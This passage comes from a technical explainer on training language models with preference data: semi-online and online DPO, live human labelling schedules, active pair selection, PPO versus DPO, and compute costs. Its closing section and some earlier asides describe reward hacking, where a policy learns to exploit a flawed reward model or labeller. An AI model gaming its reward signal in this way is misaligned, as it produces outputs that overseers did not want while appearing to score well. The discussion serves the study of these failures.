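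An $s$ of about 10 is a reasonable starting point because it worked on both tasks. The developer can run short pilots to compare it with a larger value that still covers well under one pass of the data. Both pilots should use the same number of updates and the same held-out prompts, and the developer should repeat them with different random seeds if the scores are close. If the larger value is stable and scores about the same, it is worth keeping only if it saves a useful amount of time. If the larger value does worse, the developer should next try a value below 10.

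Sudden divergence doesn't always mean that $s$ is too large. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the divergence by raising epsilon in the Adam optimiser, a small constant that limits updates when gradients are close to zero. Training then converged more slowly, but a higher learning rate could compensate.

### Signs that pairs have gone stale

In the most direct test, the developer has the current policy answer a few hundred held-out prompts, labels the responses, and forms pairs from them. The developer then compares how accurately DPO's implied reward ranks these fresh pairs with its accuracy on stored pairs from other held-out prompts. If it ranks 90% of the stored pairs correctly but only 60% of the fresh ones, the policy has learned distinctions that no longer apply to its own mistakes. With semi-online training, the best time for this test is just before a refresh, when the stored responses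 are oldest.

An easier way to judge whether the stored responses need refreshing is to compute how probable they are under the current policy. The responses checked should be a random sample of everything the old model wrote, because training is meant to raise the probability of some chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones. Small changes per token add up over a long response, so even a slight fall in the average log-probability per token can mean that the policy will almost never write a stored response again, although the pair may still teach it something general.

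If the DPO loss keeps falling while the pass rate on fresh responses stays flat, reading some of the fresh failures will show whether they contain mistakes missing from the stored rejected responses.

A flat pass rate can also have a cause that refreshing won't fix. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied in every semi-online and online run. Nearly identical responses usually get the same verdict, so the developer should track the share of prompts that still give a pair. If that share is falling because the responses are too similar, a higher sampling temperature or new prompts may help more than a smaller $s$. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a reward for variety to the loss, but couldn't keep it stable throughout training.

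## Asking people for preferences during training

A reward model built before training can score the policy's newest responses, but nobody has checked its scores on responses like those. Suppose it was trained on pairs of answers of 50 to 300 words, and raters usually preferred the longer one. The policy learns to write longer answers, which soon reach 1,000 words. The reward model gives them very high scores, although most people would find them tiresome. Using it to score another million of them would repeat the mistake. A few hundred human comparisons between 300-word and 1,000-word answers could correct the reward model, because they show how people judge what the policy writes now.

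*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the general reason. The original pairs come from the starting model, whose responses mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model is least reliable on the high-reward responses that developers want. Developers can sample from the improved policy, have people label the new responses, refit the reward model and train again. This works, but it is slow and expensive, and it can't remove a bias that the raters share.

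### From game clips to weekly batches

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players with labels gathered throughout training. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on the predicted rewards, all at the same time. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so a whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

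"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting all the labels at the start, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to very long rallies. The labels came from the game's true reward instead of from people, so human error can't explain the result. But these agents began by acting at random, and their early clips contained almost no skilled play. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent, so collecting all the labels at the start probably hurts it less.

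*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a slower version of the same loop, which Anthropic used to train its assistant. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers deployed several snapshots of the policy to crowdworkers at once.

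To test whether the new comparisons helped, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 between responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 between responses from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that labelling better responses helps, though the experiment can't separate the effect of using the updated policies from that of picking the best of several responses. The training prompts also differed, because each run drew them from its own comparisons.

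Anthropic's final reward model was less accurate on the fresh comparisons. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from the best-of-several responses and 67% of those from the updated policies. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and each label becomes less certain because the responses are closer in quality.

Meta collected comparisons every week for its Llama 2 chat models, over 1.4 million in all. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if nobody updates it on the newest policy's responses. Meta therefore gathered new labels before each round of tuning. Raters wrote a prompt and compared responses from two versions of the model. Meta trained the first four versions to imitate the responses that the reward model scored highest, and added PPO only after that.

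Old data remained useful. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta started with 1.5 million open-source pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout. The policy's own earlier responses were useful too. Meta trained the third version of the policy only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all the earlier versions fixed the problem.

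### Updating after every 64 labels

A weekly cadence leaves the reward model up to a week behind the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how much a faster cycle could save. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64. Each prompt received one label, on one pair of responses. The table describes their four schemes.

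| Scheme | Who writes the labelled responses | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round of training | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), restarting both from their initial weights |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with pairs chosen for their uncertainty | After every batch |

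The offline scheme also trains the policy on responses it has just written, and only the labels used to train the reward model are old. The comparison therefore gives evidence about what newer labels add, as well as about the value of fresh responses.

In the online scheme, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them at random. The code updates the reward model on the 64 answers and then updates the policy. For a response $y$ paired with another response $y'$, the size and direction of the policy update depend on

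$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that people would prefer $y$. The small constant $\epsilon$ is what Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. If $p = 0.8$ and there is no nudge, the better response gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, chosen here for illustration, they get +0.35 and −0.25. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights.

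Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both left the policy weaker. A plausible explanation is that training moved probability from poor responses to nonsense, as can also happen in DPO. The nudge slightly favours every sampled response. Because the sampler draws only from the five most probable tokens at each step, favouring its output moves probability away from unlikely tokens.

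The reward model also lets the policy train on more pairs than people label. After every batch, the policy trains on the pairs that the labeller saw and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts. It then trains on two more pairs for each of 64 new, unlabelled prompts, which brings the total to about 256 pairs from 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online scheme. This suggests that a developer who pays for labels during training should keep a reward model, though another team might tune the direct version better. The comparison is little evidence about PPO, which none of the four schemes uses.

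### How the uncertainty model chooses a pair

The information-directed scheme replaces the random choice of pair. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each has a part that learns from the labels and a random part that never changes. The networks make similar predictions where labels are plentiful, because the learning part can compensate for the random one, but they disagree where labels are scarce, because the random parts still affect their predictions.

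Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that people will prefer one response to the other, and the code picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all 100 networks predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero, and a label would be close to a coin toss. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would be evidence against half of the networks' predictions. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so selecting by the average alone would treat the two pairs as equally uncertain.

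In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which have no meaningful difference for a labeller to judge. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The method can miss errors that all the networks share. They all take the same internal features of the same model as input, so if those features make a false claim look sound, the networks may agree on the wrong answer, and the method would then never send the pair to a person. Adding a few randomly chosen pairs to each batch would guard against this.

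### What the tenfold saving means

With information-directed selection, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate over the starting policy as 200,000 labels gave offline. However, the labels were simulated by a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Each label was sampled from the reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, which added noise but didn't simulate fatigue, differences between raters or changes in their standards over time.

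The same simulator measured the final win rates, so a policy could have raised its score partly by learning the simulator's quirks. A test with real raters, or even with a different reward model as judge, would show how much of the gain remains.

The tenfold figure also doesn't isolate the value of asking during training. The offline scheme, as Asghari and colleagues describe it, lacks the nudge and trains the policy on random pairs rather than on the best and worst of 16. Some of the saving may therefore come from making better use of the reward model once it exists. A fairer test would give the offline scheme the same policy updates. Asghari and colleagues also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

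The paper's most striking number is a 1,000-fold saving, with a million online labels matching a billion offline ones. Nobody ran either experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rates to a curve,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and then extended it. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number in the experiments. The curve also assumes that every scheme would approach a 100% win rate given enough labels. Small errors in $b$ matter a great deal at that distance. With $b = 0.10$, halving the remaining gap to 100% takes about 1,000 times as many labels, but with $b = 0.12$ it takes about 320 times as many. The tenfold saving is a measurement with a simulated labeller, while the 1,000-fold saving is closer to a guess.

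### When choosing pairs beats random pairs

Other experiments have found much less benefit from choosing pairs carefully. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which three reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random pairs with an active method for online DPO, on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The active method gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

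Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection hardly changed accuracy. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

These results don't contradict the Gemma 9B experiment, because the selectors measure different things. The selector in *Random Is Hard to Beat* picks the prompts on which the policy's output is most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. But a policy can write varied poems even when the training data is already enough to predict which ones people like. A large implicit reward gap means that the policy already ranks one response well above the other, so a label changes the policy much only if that ranking is wrong. Disagreement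 between reward models is meant to estimate where people's preferences are still uncertain given the labels collected so far, which neither variety nor the reward gap measures.

The baselines also differ. *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives both methods fresh responses and fresh labels, so its comparison isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The tenfold saving is relative to offline labels, so it also includes the gains from updating continually.

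*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is a middle case, because it uses a reward-model ensemble to select prompts but trains the policy with DPO. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. If the votes are split, the prompt goes to the labeller. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The boundary between split votes and agreement adapts to each batch. The policy learns from both sets of labels, but the ensemble learns only from the labeller's, since training it on its own predictions would reinforce its errors.

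On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AERO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval with 18,300 labels from the labeller. An earlier active method, SEA, needed 27,300 to reach the same rate, and ordinary online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. This comparison used a single run. On a 1-billion-parameter model, Singhal and colleagues also tested a version that sent the same proportion of prompts to the labeller as AERO but chose them at random. AERO had the higher win rate, averaged over three runs, at every label budget where the two could be compared, so its saving in labels doesn't come only from letting the ensemble label more prompts.

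| Work | What the selector looks for | How the policy learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs on which 100 reward networks disagree | Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Under 20,000 labels matched 200,000 offline ones |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Prompts with varied output, then pairs with a large implicit-reward gap | Online DPO | No consistent gain over random pairs |
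| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts on which reward models prefer different responses | Online DPO, partly on the ensemble's labels | Better than random routing at equal budgets |

All three rely on automatic labellers. AERO's is deterministic, so it always labels a given pair the same way. People will disagree on some of the pairs that an ensemble is uncertain about, because the answer depends on taste. With enough labels, the networks' predictions for such pairs should settle near 50%, and the ensemble should stop selecting them, but a developer might pay for many labels before that happens. To try to avoid this, AERO drops pairs that most of its reward models score as nearly even.

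Two other methods keep track of which comparisons the data lacks. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses. It adds a bonus to online DPO, which is larger for differences that past comparisons cover poorly. In the simplest case, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda + n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier comparisons of that kind and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus falls to half its initial value after 3 comparisons and a tenth after 99, so it rewards the policy less and less for exploring differences that people have already judged.

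A developer who can't keep raters available during training can still choose in advance which pairs they will compare. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of responses from the starting model and choose all the comparisons before any are labelled. Their criterion estimates how well a set of comparisons would determine the parameters that matter most to the final policy. They report that, in DPO experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's assistant data, it makes better use of a fixed budget than common selection rules. Raters can label the selected pairs in one batch, but the pairs can't include mistakes that the policy starts making later.

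### Working out a labelling schedule

Human labels take time to collect, unlike simulated ones. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds. At an hour a round, that is 13 days if people work around the clock, or about eight weeks of eight-hour days. At one batch a week, it would take six years, so a team that collects labels weekly needs far larger batches.

The total time depends on how fast people label and how much time each round loses to other work:

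$$\text{total time} = \frac{N m}{R} + \frac{N}{B}\,d$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $m$ the time per label, $R$ the number of raters and $B$ the batch size. The delay $d$ covers writing the responses, sending them out, waiting for the last rater and updating the models.

Frequent model updates lengthen a project proportionally more when there are more raters. Suppose a comparison takes 5 minutes and six raters share the work. They label a batch of 64 in about 53 minutes, then wait 7 minutes for the next batch. Over the whole project, labelling takes 278 hours and the delays add about 35. Batches of 640 would cut the delays to under 4 hours, but that would shorten the project by only a tenth. With 64 raters, labelling takes 26 hours and the delays still take 35, so the raters spend more than half the project waiting, and the larger batches would halve the total time.

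The time that active selection adds matters less when labelling is slow. If choosing pairs at random takes one minute of computing and choosing them actively takes 20, a round with an hour of human labelling grows from 61 minutes to 80. That may be worthwhile if it saves even a third of the labels. With an automatic judge that answers in seconds, the extra 19 minutes would make up most of the round.

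Live human labels are expensive, but a developer may need far fewer of them than offline labels. At 5 minutes each, 200,000 offline labels take nearly 17,000 hours of work, while 20,000 live labels take under 1,700. If this tenfold saving held for real people, it would justify a good deal of waiting for labels during training.

### Delay

Raters can keep working during updates if the policy generates the next batch while they label the last one. Each label then describes a policy one round old, but with batches of 64 the policy changes little in a round. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones, which suggests that such a short delay is harmless. However, it does weaken active selection somewhat, because the ensemble selects the second batch before it is trained on labels from the first, so both batches may target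 the same uncertainty.

Labels for easy comparisons and labels from fast raters arrive first, so they would dominate the early updates if the model were updated on each label as it came in. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors' uneven pace had concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations in Atari games. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule. Waiting for a complete batch avoids most of this problem, and limiting each rater's share of the batch also helps.

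### Rater drift

Over several weeks, raters may become quicker, more tired or harder to impress. A team that works around the clock may also have different people labelling at night. The reward model can't separate a change in the raters from a change in the responses. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human labels sometimes worked only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They mention inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason, but they didn't measure its effect separately.

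A team can test for rater drift by adding a few pairs from a fixed pool to every batch, with labels it settled at the start. The pool should be large enough that raters rarely see the same pair twice. Agreement on the new pairs alone isn't a reliable test, because it should fall anyway as the policy's responses become more alike. If agreement falls on the new pairs but stays level on the fixed ones, the new pairs are harder. If it falls on both, the raters have probably changed.

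Three such pairs in every 64 use about 5% of the budget and, at 24 rounds a day, give 72 checks a day and 504 a week. With agreement around 70%, chance alone could produce a difference of 15 points between two days but only about 6 points between two weeks. The test can catch a gradual change over weeks, but it will probably miss a sudden problem on one day unless the problem is severe.

### Between rounds

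While people sleep, the policy can keep training against the current reward model, but each update moves its responses further from the ones people have judged. Asghari and colleagues limited this to one unlabelled batch of prompts for each labelled batch. A developer could instead pause training when the policy's KL divergence from the checkpoint that generated the last labelled batch passes a preset limit. The next morning's batch can then mix responses from several checkpoints, as Anthropic did.

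AERO's approach also helps when people aren't available, since its ensemble can still label the prompts on which its members agree. People should still check a small random sample of those labels. If they often disagree with the ensemble, its members share a mistake, and the policy should stop learning from the ensemble's labels until the reward models have been corrected.

The first rounds can use old pairs, even if other raters labelled them. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) estimates how competent the earlier raters were and weights their preferences accordingly. Its analysis assumes a much simpler problem than training a language model, and its online feedback consists of numerical scores, but the same principle applies here. Old labels give the reward model a starting point, and new ones can override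 them where they conflict.

The rate of labelling can change during training. Christiano and colleagues decreased it in inverse proportion to elapsed training time, so the second half of a run received about as many labels as the quarter before it. This gives the reward model enough labels to learn from early on and still leaves some for new behaviour.

To decide when to stop collecting labels, a developer can set aside part of each new batch and test the existing reward model on it before updating. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch of Llama 2 labels for testing. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of the new comparisons. If the existing model predicts 60% of the preferences and the updated one predicts 67%, training on the new labels is correcting real errors. If the existing model already predicts 67%, another round of similar labels will add little, and the money is better spent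 on new prompts or more careful raters.

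## Deciding whether to train with PPO or GRPO

DPO can learn from responses generated and labelled during training, so having a judge available at that stage isn't enough reason to choose PPO or GRPO. Both need more compute and tuning than offline DPO, so they are worth using only if they produce a clearly better policy from the same judgements.

### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes one of the broadest comparisons. The researchers started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and measured six kinds of ability with 11 benchmarks. They first ran DPO on 14 public datasets. The average score was 56.8 before training. DPO on a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it to 51.5, while DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 61.0. The paper reports that good data improved instruction following and truthfulness by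 up to 8 points, though its results show that truthfulness rose by nearly 13. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

The researchers then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used it to score the policy's own responses to the same prompts.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
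| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's assistant data) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's scores differed by up to 6.3 points between datasets. PPO's largest average gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while its truthfulness score was 2.5 points lower. The safety gain comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was slightly lower than DPO's on average.

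A 0.7-point gap is small enough for ordinary variation between runs to matter. The paper gives PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in one place and 61.7 in another, apparently with the same settings. PPO's win on all five datasets is more persuasive, but only PPO had fresh responses. Online DPO matched GRPO in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, so fresh responses may account for much of PPO's lead.

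Better reward models did little to improve PPO's results. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the gain from picking the best of 16 responses, from 5.8 points to 10.3, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it got slightly worse. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model by its benchmark score alone.

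PPO can also use unlabelled prompts. With the larger reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. But unlabelled prompts can also lower performance. When the researchers moved to a Llama 3 model and added unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. Online DPO can use unlabelled prompts too, so this is another advantage of generating responses during training rather than of PPO's loss.

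### Programming problems and the cost of poor tuning

PPO's lead over DPO was much larger in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter coding model, on contest problems. Test cases supplied the labels for both methods. The APPS columns show the share of problems the model solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests.

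| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After offline DPO, Code Llama wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its score of zero reflects a failed run more than the best DPO could do. The preference pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which Code Llama hadn't written.

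Iterative DPO on APPS used the model's own programs, five per problem. But when none of the five passed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The fine-tuned model solved only 3.9% of competition-level test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard, about 96% of the pairs at that level compared a solution from the dataset with a failed program from the model. The policy could lower its loss on those pairs by learning to recognise whether a program came from the dataset or the model.

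Poorly tuned PPO could do much worse than DPO. A model trained with a basic version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as before training. Normalising the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. These changes added 26 points, compared with the 10 points by which tuned PPO beat iterative DPO. A team new to PPO should therefore expect to spend several runs on tuning and to compare each one with the starting model. Even tuned PPO didn't help the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, which solved 30.0% of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

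Iterative DPO, which refreshes the responses, closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO on chat data. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.611 to offline DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. On a safety dataset, iterative DPO produced safe answers as often as PPO did, but its answers were less helpful.

The newer result that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO makes it less likely that DPO's loss was the main problem in these experiments, though it isn't direct evidence about PPO. So far, the evidence for training on fresh responses is much stronger than the evidence for any particular loss.

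### When judging is easier than writing

It is puzzling that a reward model should help, because it learns from the same pairs as DPO. Using it to score newly sampled responses adds no information about people's preferences beyond what those pairs contain. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the best solution for each.

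In practice, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both the offline and online runs. For the online runs, they trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same pairs as the offline policy. The policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

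| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model took as many update steps as one pass of offline DPO, so its 6-point lead can't come from extra training.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging can be easier to learn than producing. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easier than finding those two factors from the product. Similarly, a reader can often tell that a summary misses the main point without being able to write a good one. A reward model has to learn only the check. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well on that check, which narrows the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple check.

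DPO has to learn more from the same pairs because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. At each point in a response, the policy must know how promising every possible next token is. In the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the value of adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

and the best policy picks each token with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The reward $r$ may be a simple check of the finished response, but $Q$ combines the result of that check over every way the response could continue.

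Several experiments support this explanation over the alternatives. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that the check is simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised the win rate, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from more generated data. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both were trained on the same pairs.

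If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging an output is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. When summaries could be only two words long, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary, online DPO gave no improvement. A judge that knows the human summary could copy it, so judging a summary by this reward takes the same knowledge as writing a good one.

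These results support the prediction, but they don't rule out other explanations. A starting policy can cover most of the good two-word summaries in a few samples, so the coverage argument also predicts little gain. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model wasn't given the human summary for a new post, so its scores may have been inaccurate.

This suggests that online training helps most when answers are long and simple to check, as with programs that have good tests. It helps less with short outputs such as sentiment labels. Each new verdict from a verifier or a person also adds information that wasn't in the old pairs, which a reward model can't do.

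### When the models can't represent the answer

The two routes are equivalent only under ideal conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. One example is the one-parameter policy that could never rank responses A, B and C correctly.

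Reinforcement learning with a reward model, offline DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on which model is misspecified and how. If the reward model and the policy have equivalent limits and neither can represent the truth, online DPO can outperform the other two. For training on limited samples, Shi and colleagues also construct a case with a sparse reward, roughly one that depends on only a few of many possible features, and show that fitting a reward model then takes far fewer samples than DPO.

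Developers can't easily measure how misspecified a language model is, so they can't use this analysis to choose a method for a new project. It is still a reason to distrust general claims that one method is better, because the better method can change with the model or task.

### What online training costs

PPO's memory use comes from the number of models it uses. With the Adam optimiser, a common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. The table applies this estimate to models with 13 billion parameters and leaves out the memory for generating text and for intermediate results.

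| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 234 GB |
| Online DPO or GRPO, with a verifier program | Policy | Reference | 234 GB |
| Online DPO or GRPO, with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 260 GB |
| PPO, with a reward model | Policy, value function | Reference, reward model | 468 GB |

Offline DPO can save a little more memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then unloading that model. GRPO and online DPO both generate several responses to each prompt, so they need similar amounts of compute.

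Generation takes most of the time. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it took more than 95% of PPO's running time. Training the reward model took about ten hours, and PPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts then took three days on the larger of the project's two TPU cluster sizes, which was twice the smaller. DPO took nine hours on the same data, but the paper doesn't give the cluster size for that run. Including the reward model's training, PPO therefore used between 9 and 18 times as much computing as DPO.

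Generating responses in larger batches is much faster, but the policy then trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself. With batches of 512 prompts instead of 64, PPO took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Using batches of 256 prompts with four responses per prompt took 32 hours and scored 61.4. PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points, so the fastest setting could lose most of that lead.

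A second or third pass over the prompts didn't improve PPO either, and training sometimes collapsed. Making several updates on each batch of responses also made training unstable.

Before paying for PPO, a developer could consider whether the same money would be better spent on data. Evidence from Tülu 2 suggests that moving from a mediocre dataset to a good one raises scores by several points, and testing many datasets with DPO costs about as much as one PPO run.

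### A research agent trained offline

Online training costs even more for agents that use paid services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading many pages. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the full run took about 17 to 25 hours, and the searches cost about $350. Sending so many searches at once also risked hitting the limits of outside services, and the live web can change during training.

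They then trained a similar agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 example runs from stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for correctness, logic and overall quality. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. DPO on these pairs raised the agent's score on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

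Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero because training itself needs no searches, but collecting the data required them. Their tasks took an average of about 11 tool calls, and they price searches at $1 per thousand. If every call were a search, the 33,000 example runs would have cost about $370, not counting the discarded runs and the attempts for DPO. The saving comes from reusing the data, since a developer can train ten versions of the agent on it without paying for another search.

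OffSeeker's results are good for its size. The closest rival trained with reinforcement learning, WebExplorer-8B, beat it on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. But the two agents learned from different data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much either agent's second stage of training contributed. Each agent's scores before and after that stage are more informative.

| Agent | Second stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
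|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | Reinforcement learning | not reported | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | Reinforcement learning | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to DeepDive but as much as 16 points to WebSailor-V2. OffSeeker shows that a small team can build a competitive agent without online training, but not that online training would have added little. The WebSailor-V2 result suggests that it sometimes adds a lot, which would fit Swamy and colleagues' prediction that online training's advantage should grow on long tasks with many steps.

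### How online training finds a labeller's mistakes

Random label errors mostly slow online training. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce whatever the labeller wrongly rewards.

Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point higher than a good answer. A fixed set of 10,000 pairs sampled from this policy would contain about 20 such answers, so DPO would have few examples from which to learn the mistake. In online training, each update that rewards the bad answer makes it more common in the next batch, which gives the policy more chances to learn it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the shared objective multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, raising its share from 0.1% to about 96%.

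Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated a large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The small model's scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a curve of the form

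$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

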